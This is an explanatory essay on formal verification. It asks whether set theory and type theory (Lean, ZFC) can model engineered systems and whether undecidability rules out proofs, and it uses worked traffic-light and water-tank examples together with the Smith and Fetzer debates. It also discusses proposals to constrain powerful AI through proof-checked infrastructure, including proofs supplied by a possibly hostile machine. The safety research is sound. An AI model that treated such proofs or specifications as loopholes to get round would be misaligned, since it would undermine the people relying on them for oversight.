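# Can set theory or type theory describe real systems, and does undecidability prevent verifying them?

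## What exactly is being claimed?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what its designers require. An engineer describes the system and the requirement in the same precise language, then proves as a theorem that the described system meets the requirement. Alan Turing gave a proof of this kind for a program in 1949, and chip makers have routinely run automatic provers on their designs since about 2000. Engineers use formal verification mostly where a single failure would do serious damage, because a proof covers every run that the description allows, while testing covers only some inputs.

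Some researchers want to prove the safety of the infrastructure that powerful AI systems will run on and act through. Their case relies on two claims about logic, both of which critics reject. The first is that the standard foundations of mathematics can describe any engineered system. The second is that undecidability theorems, such as Turing's on the halting problem, do not prevent such proofs, because engineers verify systems they have designed rather than arbitrary programs.

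### A traffic light

Take a junction of two roads, north–south and east–west, with one light for each. A controller steps through four phases: green/red, amber/red, red/green, red/amber, and then green/red again. The list of phases, together with the rule for moving from each to the next, is a *model*: a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings about which one can prove theorems. This model contains no bulbs, no wiring and no drivers. (Logicians also use the word for a structure in which a set of axioms is true, a "model of the axioms", which is a different thing.)

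The requirement is that the two lights never show green together. Number the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write NS(t) and EW(t) for the colours at step t. The *specification*, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, is then:

for every t, not (NS(t) = green and EW(t) = green)

This is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. If the controller breaks it, a finite recording can show the violation, such as a single photograph of two greens. No finite recording can show a violation of "every waiting driver eventually gets a green", because however long the driver has waited, the light might still change at the next step.

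At step 0 the east–west light is red. Each of the four moves ends in a phase with at least one red light. So at least one light is red at every step, which proves that the two lights are never both green.

A person can follow that argument, but a simple machine can't check it, because it is in English and relies on the reader to see that each step follows. A *formal system* removes the need for that judgment by using a precise language, a list of axioms, and a list of inference rules, such as the rule that lets us write down "Q" once we have "P" and "if P then Q". A *proof* is then a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. A program called a *proof checker* can test each line. People and AI systems write proofs of this kind in proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), where a small program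 called the kernel checks them.

### Set theory and type theory

The usual foundation of mathematics is ZFC, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Ernst Zermelo published the first version in 1908, and Skolem, Fraenkel and von Neumann later brought it to its present form. Zermelo's version avoided Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly if it was not. The language of ZFC has one basic relation, membership. The theory has ten axioms, counting each of two infinite families of axioms as one. They include the axioms that two sets with the same elements are equal and that an infinite set exists. Everything else is built from sets: 0 is the empty set, 1 is the set whose only element is 0, 2 is the set of 0 and 1, and a function is a set of ordered pairs. The history of the traffic light is a function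 from step numbers to pairs of colours, so it is a set too. This does not require believing that numbers really are sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* makes this point for the real numbers, where what matters is that the set-theoretic version satisfies the same axioms.

In type theory, every object has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number to natural number", and the system rejects an expression whose types do not fit before anyone asks whether it is true. Propositions are also types, and the objects of such a type are its proofs. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has its stated type, which compilers for many programming languages do routinely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's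 *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) describes one such theory as a full-scale system meant to do for constructive mathematics what Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory does for classical mathematics. In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must show how to construct it. Lean and Rocq use a relative of this type theory, and their users can add the axiom of choice and reason classically. The choice between set theory and type theory makes no difference for describing a traffic light.

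### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

The work of checking a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length. For example, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python, runs in linear time and handles any ZFC proof.

Finding the proof is a search through strings of symbols, and the number of strings grows exponentially with length. With 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and a serious formal proof is far longer than that. Splitting the goal makes the search much smaller. If finding the whole proof takes a search through 2^(2n) candidates, finding two halves separately takes 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. But someone has to come up with the right halfway point, and that is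 often the hard part of the mathematics.

This asymmetry attracts people worried about AI because nobody has to trust the author of a proof. If a correct checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if a stranger or a hostile machine supplied it. Omohundro noted in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) that proof checkers are short enough for people to write and inspect directly. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a person reads the short statement at the end of the argument and the formal system checks the long mechanical part. The person still has to decide whether the statement is the right one.

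Proof search has advanced quickly. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code without human help, but hoped one soon would. In April 2026 *Asking the Right Question* reported that formal methods were within practical reach in a way they had not been five years earlier. By then Amazon's cloud division was using Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules, and DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by proving theorems in Lean.

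### How the two claims arose

The claim about foundations began with a 2013 post by Omohundro, who wrote that most formal-methods systems use first-order predicate logic to encode Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, category theory (the mathematics of objects and the maps between them) or higher-order type theory. This is slightly imprecise, since Lean and Rocq use type theory directly as their logic rather than encoding it in first-order logic. The claim is also modest, since Omohundro described engineers building formal models of the hardware and the programming environment before they prove anything, and warned that "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on." He thought that one could constrain purely digital systems precisely, but physical ones only with some probability, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory.

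Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro made a broader claim, writing that ZFC "can encode all of mainstream mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science, economics", along with "other precise disciplines". This encoding claim depends heavily on the word "precise". If a discipline is precise to the extent that its practitioners already state it mathematically, the claim is nearly true by definition for the mathematical parts of physics or economics and doesn't cover the rest. Earlier in the paper, they make a stronger claim that isn't limited to precise disciplines: that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. Logic alone can't settle whether that is true.

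In the encoding claim, "can" means that nothing in the foundations prevents engineering from being formally codified, though nobody has finished doing it. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, list among the projects still to do that each engineering discipline "needs to be formally codified and grounded in fundamental physics". They add that many of the practices of mechanical engineers have no formal version at all. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had already widened the proposal into a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The traffic-light proof has the same ingredients on a much smaller scale.

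The design claim is a reply to an objection based on undecidability. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and people often cite this as a reason why nobody can verify software in general. In August 2024, answering a critic online, Omohundro agreed that nobody can verify general software but said that nobody needs to, because "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified".

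The idea is older than the phrase. In 2013 Omohundro wanted early autonomous systems to run only on specified hardware, with specified resources, and to shut down reliably under specified conditions. By 2023 the method was *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula had proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets the specification, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is missing or invalid, the program does not run. The machine therefore never has to work out whether a program without a proof is safe. Whoever wrote the program, human or AI, must write one that they can also prove safe.

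### Stating, proving and deciding

People on both sides of this argument use "encode", "describe" and "verify" for three different achievements.

To *state* a property is to write a formula that expresses it, as with the line about NS(t) and EW(t) above. This only requires enough vocabulary. The formula may be false, or it may be impossible to settle. For example, the continuum hypothesis is Georg Cantor's conjecture that every infinite set of real numbers has either the size of the natural numbers or the size of all the real numbers. It takes a line or two to state in ZFC, but logicians have shown that the axioms of ZFC neither prove nor refute it.

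To *prove* a property is to produce one proof of one statement about one system. For example, a program that takes a whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 always stops, because a whole number has only finitely many whole numbers below it. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent that proof, because the proof is about this program alone.

A procedure *decides* a property for a class if it always finishes and gives the right yes or no for every member. For controllers as simple as the traffic light, a procedure can decide whether two greens ever occur together by following the phases until one repeats and checking each. Turing showed that no procedure decides, for every program, whether it stops.

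The encoding claim is only about what can be stated. In the same sentence, Tegmark and Omohundro add that ZFC has proofs that are easy to check. Both claims are fair, and a reader can easily conclude from them that safety theorems about engineered systems are within reach, but neither bears on whether such a theorem has a proof or whether anyone can find it. A reader could draw the same conclusion from their example, in which they call it "quite easy" to write a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That may be true, though one still has to define "access". Proving that a real operating system meets the specification is harder, and they themselves speak of the "gargantuan effort" behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. They also set aside "don't drive humanity extinct" as a requirement too complex to start with,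 and that one is hard even to state.

Opponents tend to shift the other way, from what can be decided to what can be proved. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. The same passage offers the intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The wording resembles Rice's theorem, a result related to Turing's, that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. But Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs, and it leaves open whether a property of a particular complex system can be proved. The passage argues instead that physicists may revise the physics a proof assumed, and that a system simple enough to prove things about might need infeasible computing power.

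The design claim requires only a proof for each system that someone means to use, not a general procedure for deciding whether programs are correct. That makes it a coherent answer to the usual objection from the halting problem. It doesn't make the proofs easy, and it doesn't apply to systems that already exist in some other form.

### Two objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) states one of the main objections in a heading: "Mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world." A relay in the junction box can weld shut and leave both lights green while the theorem about the four phases remains true. Supporters of formal methods make the point too. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) says that proofs of software correctness give assurance that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification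 matches the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an invitation to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, objected that both the world model and the specification would be very hard to define, and suggested trying to define them for a biology laboratory.

The other main objection is that the design claim, even if true, may cover too little. If only systems built for checking can be checked, most existing software is excluded, and so are the large neural networks that prompted the worry. Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of this. They call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification, and they expect that the powerful programs people eventually deploy with proofs will mostly not be neural networks.

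## How is an engineered system written in set theory or type theory?

The traffic light has four phases, and each phase has exactly one successor. In most systems, the next state also depends on things the designer does not control, such as how much water people draw from a tank. The standard description of such a system, called a *transition system*, lists what can happen next. It consists of a set S of states, a set I of initial states, and a relation R, which is a set of pairs of states. The pair (s, s′) belongs to R exactly when the system can go from s to s′ in one step. A *run* is an endless sequence of states that begins in I and in which every pair of consecutive states belongs to R. To specify safety, an engineer marks some states as bad and requires that no run reaches one.

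For the traffic light, S could contain all nine pairs of colours, with green/green as the only bad one. R would contain the controller's four moves, none of which leads to green/green.

### A tank and a pump

A pump fills a water tank. The level, in whole litres, starts at 0. In each step it rises by 0 to 3 if the pump is on, and falls by 0 to 2, never below 0, if the pump is off. The pump is on exactly when the level one step earlier was at most 90, as if the sensor reading took one step to arrive. The level must never exceed 100.

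The level alone is not enough for a state. At 92 litres the water may be about to rise or about to fall, depending on whether the pump is on, and that depends on an earlier level. So a state is a pair (x, p) of a level and a pump setting. The rule doesn't settle the pump at step 0, when there is no earlier level, so someone has to choose, and here the pump starts on. Written as sets, with ℕ for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

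```
S   = ℕ × {on, off}
I   = {(0, on)}
R   = {((x, p), (x′, p′)) ∈ S × S :
         ((p = on and x ≤ x′ ≤ x + 3) or (p = off and x′ ≤ x ≤ x′ + 2))
         and (p′ = on if and only if x ≤ 90)}
Bad = {(x, p) ∈ S : x > 100}
```

The safety requirement is this sentence: for every function r from ℕ to S, if r(0) is in I and (r(t), r(t+1)) is in R for every t, then r(t) is not in Bad for any t. "Never below 0" needs no separate clause, because no natural number is below 0.

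The fastest run climbs by 3 litres a step and reaches (90, on) after thirty steps. It then goes to (93, on), because the reading one step earlier was 90, and then to (96, off). After that, the level can only stay the same or fall until the pump comes back on. The level can therefore reach 96 litres even though the switching point is 90.

Errors in definitions like these can also go unnoticed. If a mistake made the conditions in R contradictory, R would be empty and the tank would have no runs. The claim "no run reaches a bad state" would then be true only because there would be no runs to violate it. The tank's R does not have this problem, because the level can always stay the same, so every state has a successor.

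In ZFC, all of this reduces to set membership. An ordered pair (a, b) is usually defined as the set {{a}, {a, b}}, which records which element comes first. If 1 stands for "on" and 0 for "off", the initial state (0, on) is {{0}, {0, 1}}. Since 1 is the set {0} and 2 is the set {0, 1}, the initial state of the tank is the set {1, 2}. This equality is a theorem of ZFC, though it is an unintended and harmless result of the encoding.

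### The same tank in Lean

In type theory the tank gets its own type:

```
structure State where
  level  : Nat
  pumpOn : Bool

def Init (s : State) : Prop :=
  s.level = 0 ∧ s.pumpOn = true

def Step (s s' : State) : Prop :=
  ((s.pumpOn = true ∧ s.level ≤ s'.level ∧ s'.level ≤ s.level + 3) ∨
   (s.pumpOn = false ∧ s'.level ≤ s.level ∧ s.level ≤ s'.level + 2)) ∧
  (s'.pumpOn = true ↔ s.level ≤ 90)

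def Run (r : Nat → State) : Prop :=
  Init (r 0) ∧ ∀ t, Step (r t) (r (t + 1))

def Safe : Prop :=
  ∀ r : Nat → State, Run r → ∀ t, (r t).level ≤ 100
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, `Bool` has the two values true and false, and `Prop` is the type of propositions. The symbols ∧, ∨, ↔ and ∀ mean "and", "or", "if and only if" and "for every". `Step` takes two states and returns a proposition, so it serves the same purpose as the set R. Each line has the same content as the corresponding line of the set-theory version.

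In ZFC one can ask whether 1 is a member of the initial state, and the answer happens to be yes, whereas in Lean the question is a type error, as is comparing a pump setting with a level. Type checking doesn't catch every slip, though. If someone typed 95 for 100 in the last line, Lean would still accept the definition of `Safe`, even though the run above would make `Safe` false.

To prove `Safe`, an engineer has to construct an object of that type, which requires an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The engineer could also build the safety condition into the type of the level by replacing `Nat` with the type of natural numbers each paired with a proof that it is at most 100. It would then be impossible to write down a bad state, but the engineer would have to supply the same safety argument when defining a controller that computes the next state.

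### Programs

A program is also a transition system. Its state consists of the values of its variables and the line it has reached, and each instruction permits certain steps from one state to another. This works the same way in set theory and type theory.

Type theory also offers a more direct route. Lean is itself a programming language, so one can write the program as a Lean function and prove theorems about it. However, *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) explains that, for Lean to be a consistent foundation, its functions cannot have side effects such as printing, and they must provably terminate. Functions must terminate because proofs are programs, and a "proof" that only called itself could be declared to have any type, so it could prove any statement.

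Programs that may loop, or that change memory, are therefore represented in the logic as data, as program text with a separate definition of what each construct does. *CrossCheck I* (2026), which proves bounds on the resources that imperative programs use, describes C functions in a small language called mini-C. Its modelling assumptions are that a C function means what its mini-C description means, that unsigned arithmetic can be treated as integer arithmetic (although C's unsigned numbers wrap round to 0 at the top of their range), and that no other code writes to the tracked global variables while the function runs. The proofs have no gaps and use at most Lean's three standard axioms, but the parser that reads the input is unverified.

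### Real numbers

Using whole litres is a simplification, and engineers usually want real numbers. In set theory, integers are built from pairs of natural numbers, and rationals from pairs of integers. A real number can then be defined as a *Dedekind cut*, which is a set of rationals that has no largest member and contains every rational below each of its members. The set can't be empty or contain all the rationals. The square root of 2 is the set of rationals that are negative or have a square less than 2.

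Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, uses another classical construction of the real numbers. It starts with sequences of rationals whose terms eventually come as close together as one likes, and treats two sequences as the same number if their difference tends to 0. This step needs `Quot.sound`, one of the three axioms that *CrossCheck I* names, which makes related objects equal in the type formed by gluing them together. Under the other two, equivalent propositions are equal and one can choose an element from any non-empty type. Real numbers built from sequences obey the same laws as those built from cuts, and engineers use only these laws.

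A real-valued tank level requires replacing `Nat` with ℝ and adding a condition that the level is at least 0, because real numbers can be negative. A computer cannot in general execute definitions about real numbers, and Lean marks many of them "noncomputable". The actual controller will use rounded numbers, so the effect of rounding needs a separate argument.

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. This causes no contradiction, because the theorems about division require a nonzero divisor, but it can change what a formula means. Zhang and Pong (2026), in *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory*, had this problem with the capacitor. Its impedance, the resistance it offers to alternating current, is 1/(jωC), where ω is the frequency, C the capacitance and j the square root of −1. At zero frequency a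 capacitor blocks current completely, but in Lean the formula gives an impedance of 0, the same as a plain wire. Zhang and Pong therefore defined impedance as a type with two cases, a finite number or an open circuit, and stated Ohm's law separately for each.

The theorem about chemical reactions in *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026) bounds the logarithms of concentrations. On paper, such a bound implies that no concentration is zero. Mathlib sets log 0 to 0, so the Lean version has to state positivity separately. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022) first tried to express that a quantity is constant by setting its derivative to 0. Lean also returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so they had to add the requirement that the motion is smooth.

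### Differential equations and probabilities

In continuous time there is no next state, so a differential equation replaces R. A run becomes a function from the non-negative real numbers to states, and the equation constrains its rate of change. For the tank, the rate would lie between 0 and 3 while the pump is on and between −2 and 0 while it is off. In set theory, the equation's solutions are a subset of all functions from the non-negative real numbers to states. In type theory, Bobbin and colleagues defined a structure called `motion`, which contains functions for position, velocity and acceleration, along with proofs that velocity is the derivative of position and acceleration is the derivative of velocity. They then derived the textbook formulas for constant acceleration.

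One theory can cover both systems that change in steps and systems that change in continuous time. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, describe a system by a map Φ that takes a time t and a state x to the state reached from x after t. Time can be any ordered set, such as the whole numbers or the real numbers. A point is *stable* if the system stays as near to it as one likes whenever it starts near enough. Doll and Shames prove Lyapunov's classical criterion, which says that a point is stable if some energy-like quantity is zero only at that point and never increases along a run. Their proof does not use continuity of Φ, so it also applies to hybrid systems, in which a switch, such as a pump cutting out, interrupts a smooth flow. The tank does not fit this format directly, because Φ returns a single state and the tank has several possible successors.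 Their other main theorem, about feedback loops, uses relations instead of functions, so it does not need the usual assumption that the loop has exactly one response to each input.

Stating that a function solves an equation is easier than proving that a solution exists. A standard theorem guarantees a solution for a short time, but the solution might go to infinity. According to Doll and Shames, Mathlib still had no general theorem for solutions that last for all time in July 2026, so nobody could yet give a complete Lean proof of the general stability results for differential equations.

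Probability rests on measure theory in both foundations. A probability space consists of a set of outcomes, a collection of subsets called events, and a function that gives each event a number between 0 and 1, gives the whole set 1, and adds up over events that do not overlap. For the tank, the outcomes are whole runs. If all four possible rises were equally likely while the pump is on, the fastest climb to 96 litres, 32 full rises in a row, would have a probability of 1 in 4^32, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A specification could then limit the probability that the level exceeds some mark, whereas the relation R treats every run alike. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) needed about 2,500 lines of Lean to supply a probability library for its proofs, because Mathlib then had measure theory but no such library.

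### Theories as predicates

`Run` is a predicate, true of some functions and false of others. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from the 1950s onwards that one can state a scientific theory in the same way, by defining a set-theoretic predicate. With J. C. C. McKinsey and A. C. Sugar, he did this for Newtonian mechanics in 1953. Roughly, a set of particles, a stretch of time, and functions for mass, position and force together form "a system of particle mechanics" exactly when the masses are positive, the positions change smoothly enough to have accelerations, and mass times acceleration equals total force. Newton's laws are part of this definition, so nobody has to add them to the axioms of set theory. Whether the planets satisfy the definition is an empirical question.

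Structures in Lean come very close to this. Bobbin and colleagues define a thermodynamic system as five functions, for pressure, volume, temperature, amount of substance and energy. An ideal gas is such a system together with a constant R and a proof that pressure times volume equals amount times R times temperature in every state. From this they prove Boyle's law, that pressure times volume stays constant, for any ideal gas whose temperature and amount do not change. They also had to choose the order of the quantifiers. In Boyle's law, a single constant k equals pressure times volume in every state. If k could differ between states, the statement would be true of any gas.

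*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) recommends this style for physics in general. A physicist can begin from the equations of one calculation and prove what follows, without first deriving the equations from a deeper theory. The alternative is Lean's `axiom` command, which adds a physical law to the statements that Lean accepts without proof. The paper discourages this because two incompatible axioms would make every statement provable. If the incompatible laws are in a definition instead, the contradiction affects only theorems about that definition, which hold trivially because nothing satisfies it, just as a tank with no runs is trivially safe.

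### How much physics and engineering is there in Lean?

As of late 2026, pure mathematics is far ahead of other subjects in formalization. On 24 September 2026 Mathlib held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems by 772 contributors, as Krippendorf and colleagues report. In the same month Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Physics has a smaller shared library, Physlib, formed by merging PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. *AxQM* (2026) lists results in PhysLean from classical mechanics, relativity, condensed matter, quantum field theory and string theory, and more than a thousand theorems in Lean-QuantumInfo. *AxQM* also turns the exercises of a standard quantum computing textbook into Lean problems.

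Some of the formalised physics is advanced. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quantum field in four dimensions for particles that do not interact, and proves that it satisfies a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories. The first release assumed three known mathematical results. Later releases, some by other contributors, proved or avoided all three, so the theorem now depends only on Lean and Mathlib. OpenAI has also released a proof, formalised in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an external force.

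Formalisation has turned up mistakes in published work. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a stability condition for a model with two Higgs fields, and the formal version showed that the condition misses some edge cases. Bobbin and colleagues' manuscript on how gases stick to surfaces had the wrong symbol in one printed equation, which they and the reviewers missed but a reader of the preprint noticed. The Lean version would have failed the checker if it had contained that error.

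Much less of ordinary engineering has been formalised. In November 2026, Zhang and Pong formalised a circuit with one resistor and one capacitor. They proved that its output is the input times 1/(1 + jωRC), where R is now the resistance. They also proved that it lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones, meaning that this factor tends to 1 as the frequency goes to 0 and to 0 as the frequency grows without limit. Their work does not yet cover general networks, component tolerances or non-ideal parts. Although one of them helps to maintain Physlib, they could not build on it because its electromagnetism was not yet far enough along. There is also formalised work on adsorption models and the gas laws in chemical engineering, and on the results of Doll and Shames in control theory. *AxQM* mentions work on power-flow analysis.

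For the disciplines that design pumps and power stations, the work has barely begun, but formalising is getting easier. Douglas and colleagues report that formalising one textbook page used to take about a week, and they estimated in March 2026 that the Mathlib community was formalising roughly one textbook every two months. They expect AI tools to speed this up enormously, and saw the tools improve a great deal during their nine-month project. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI systems are now very good at proofs but weaker at choosing definitions and organising libraries. An engineer who wants to describe a new kind of valve mainly needs definitions.

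### The safety of a program is a statement about whole numbers

None of this shortage comes from a lack of expressive power. For programs, one can show that very little power is needed.

The safety sentence for the tank is about all infinite runs, but it can be restated for finite runs, because any violation shows up after finitely many steps and every finite run can continue. A finite run is a list of states, which a single number can encode. The state (x, on) gets the number 2x + 1 and the state (x, off) gets 2x + 2, so every state has its own positive number. The run (0, on), (3, on), (6, on) becomes the list 1, 7, 13. Using these numbers as exponents of the successive primes gives 2^1 × 3^7 × 5^13 = 5,339,355,468,750, and factorising the result recovers the list.

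A mechanical check can settle whether a given number codes a run that goes wrong. Factorise it, read off the states, check that the first is the initial state, check each step against R, and see whether any level exceeds 100. This always finishes. Call the check C(n). The tank is safe exactly when

for every natural number n, C(n) fails

The same method works for any program whose states are finite pieces of data and whose individual steps a machine can check. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that statements about such checks can be written using only addition, multiplication and logical symbols. The claim that an operating system is safe is therefore the same kind of statement as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The safety claim is much longer, which makes it hard to write and prove.

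Continuous models go beyond this, since a real number can contain an infinite amount of information. The next step up is *second-order arithmetic*, which describes natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Such a set can encode a real number, or a continuous function, because a continuous function is determined by its values at the rationals. That covers most models an engineer would write. Bresolin and Mamino note in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that second-order arithmetic cannot express statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers at once.

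### Do the two foundations prove the same things?

A result that can be stated in both set theory and type theory might be provable in only one. Logicians have compared the two by translating each into the other.

Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997) gives translations in both directions between set theory and the calculus of inductive constructions, the type theory behind Rocq and, with variations, Lean. The translation into sets interprets a false proposition as the empty set and a true one as a set with one element, so all proofs of a proposition count as the same. It interprets the type of functions from A to B as the set of all functions from A to B. A type of all types that contained itself would lead to a paradox like Russell's, so type theory has an infinite sequence of *universes*, each an object of the next. A set that interprets a universe must be closed under forming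 function sets, so it must be very large. Its existence amounts to that of an *inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking the power set of a smaller set or the union of fewer than that many smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any inaccessible cardinal exists.

In the other direction, Werner encoded set theory in type theory by adapting a construction by Peter Aczel in which a set is a tree. A set consists of a type A and a function that assigns an already constructed set to each object of A, and the assigned sets are its members. The pair {E, F} uses the two-valued type `Bool`, with E assigned to true and F to false. Two sets are equal if every member of each equals some member of the other. Werner (1996) had already carried this out in the proof assistant, in *Contribution Rocq/ZF*. The axioms of ZFC then appear as theorems, though full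 ZFC requires a version of the axiom of choice in the type theory. Adding universes to the type theory corresponds to adding inaccessible cardinals to the set theory.

In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds, for each number n, the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. Together with Werner's translation, this makes Lean and the extended ZFC *equiconsistent*, meaning that if either is free of contradiction, so is the other. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly, because Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite and added features to the type theory. Later work covers some of the changes.

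Equiconsistent theories also need not prove the same sentences. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC and ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If one is consistent, so is the other, but they prove different sentences, and a proof in the second theory is not by itself a reason to believe its conclusion. In 2026 Bresolin and Mamino proved a stronger result for the sentences that matter here, those of second-order arithmetic. When such a sentence is written in the natural way in Lean and in set theory, Lean proves it exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals does. They have checked the direction from set theory to Lean in Lean.

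The theorem covers program safety because safety is an arithmetic statement, so any safety proof in Lean's type theory has a counterpart in this slightly extended set theory. Plain ZFC proves fewer arithmetic sentences, but the known examples of those it can't prove come from logic, such as the consistency of ZFC itself, and the safety of a pump is unlikely to depend on one.

### What the choice changes in practice

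An engineer mostly notices a proof assistant's library. Doll and Shames chose Lean partly because Mathlib is a single collection in which stability theory and feedback theory use the same definitions. By their account, mathematical analysis is divided among several competing libraries in Rocq and spread over a standard library and a large archive in Isabelle, another proof assistant, so using two results together can mean translating one of them first.

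The systems also differ in how much software a user has to trust. Some tools for control systems hand parts of a proof to an outside solver or computer algebra program and accept the answer. In Lean, the kernel checks every step, but the kernel is also software and can have bugs. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but some got into Lean 4's when developers extended it for speed. Carneiro then wrote a second checker in Lean, which can recheck all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original. Verifying parts of that checker uncovered one of the bugs. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem suggests a further safeguard, which is to translate Lean proofs of arithmetic statements automatically into Isabelle's version of set theory and check them there, so that a sceptic about type theory would not need to trust it. Nobody has built this translator,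 and it would first require formalising Carneiro's 2019 work in set theory.

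## If the mathematics is right, is it right about the world?

If the water tank's level sensor sticks at 50, the controller keeps the pump on, because 50 is below 90. If the water rises by 3 litres a step from empty, it passes 100 on the thirty-fourth step. The theorem that the tank is safe remains true, because the history of the broken tank is not a run of the model. The traffic-light theorem remained true for the same reason when the relay welded shut.

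An engineer who has the proof therefore knows only that if the tank behaves as the model describes, the level never exceeds 100. Nothing in Lean or ZFC can establish that the tank does behave that way, so someone has to check the sensor. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how much this undermines the idea of verification.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

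Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof of the program's correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Designers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world, and at Thule the model did not include the moon. A proof would have shown only that the program matched its specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He pointed out that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has one of how models relate to the world. Simulation does not help either, because it runs on the same model.

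Smith also described traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal and so miss bicycles, and once saw a tractor still halfway across a junction when the cross-light turned green. The controller in the first section could also turn the cross-light green while a tractor is still crossing, even if it never shows two greens at once.

### Fetzer and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went much further, arguing in *Program Verification* (1988) that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in physical machines. He wrote that verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs.

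In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and said that nobody in the field had promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had done so. Hoare had written that one can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone.

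The logician Jon Barwise repeated this quotation in a column on the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and a reader pointed out that he had dropped Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise's point still holds after the correction. As he replied, computer scientists use "environment" both for the physical surroundings of a running program and for a mathematical object that represents them. Hoare's sentence is defensible if "environment" means the mathematical object, but false if it means the physical surroundings.

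The view Fetzer attacked had some support. In his reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote that the field's goal was to eliminate testing programs on cases. But he also listed ways a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may fail, its manual may describe it incorrectly, the compiler or proof checker may have a bug, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

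Most of the thoughtful replies accepted Fetzer's premise but rejected the conclusion. Barwise saw program verification as applied mathematics, with the same weakness as the rest of it. A theorem about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits, and experience is usually the only evidence that it fits. If that made verification worthless, it would also make calculating satellite orbits worthless. Barwise also thought that computers are an unusually favourable case, because people understand well how programs behave on them. Barwise called the failure to distinguish a model from its object the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that people on both sides had committed it. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, marks this distinction by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device.

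Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a shorter refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This shows that "impossible" was too strong, although such a proof has no practical use.

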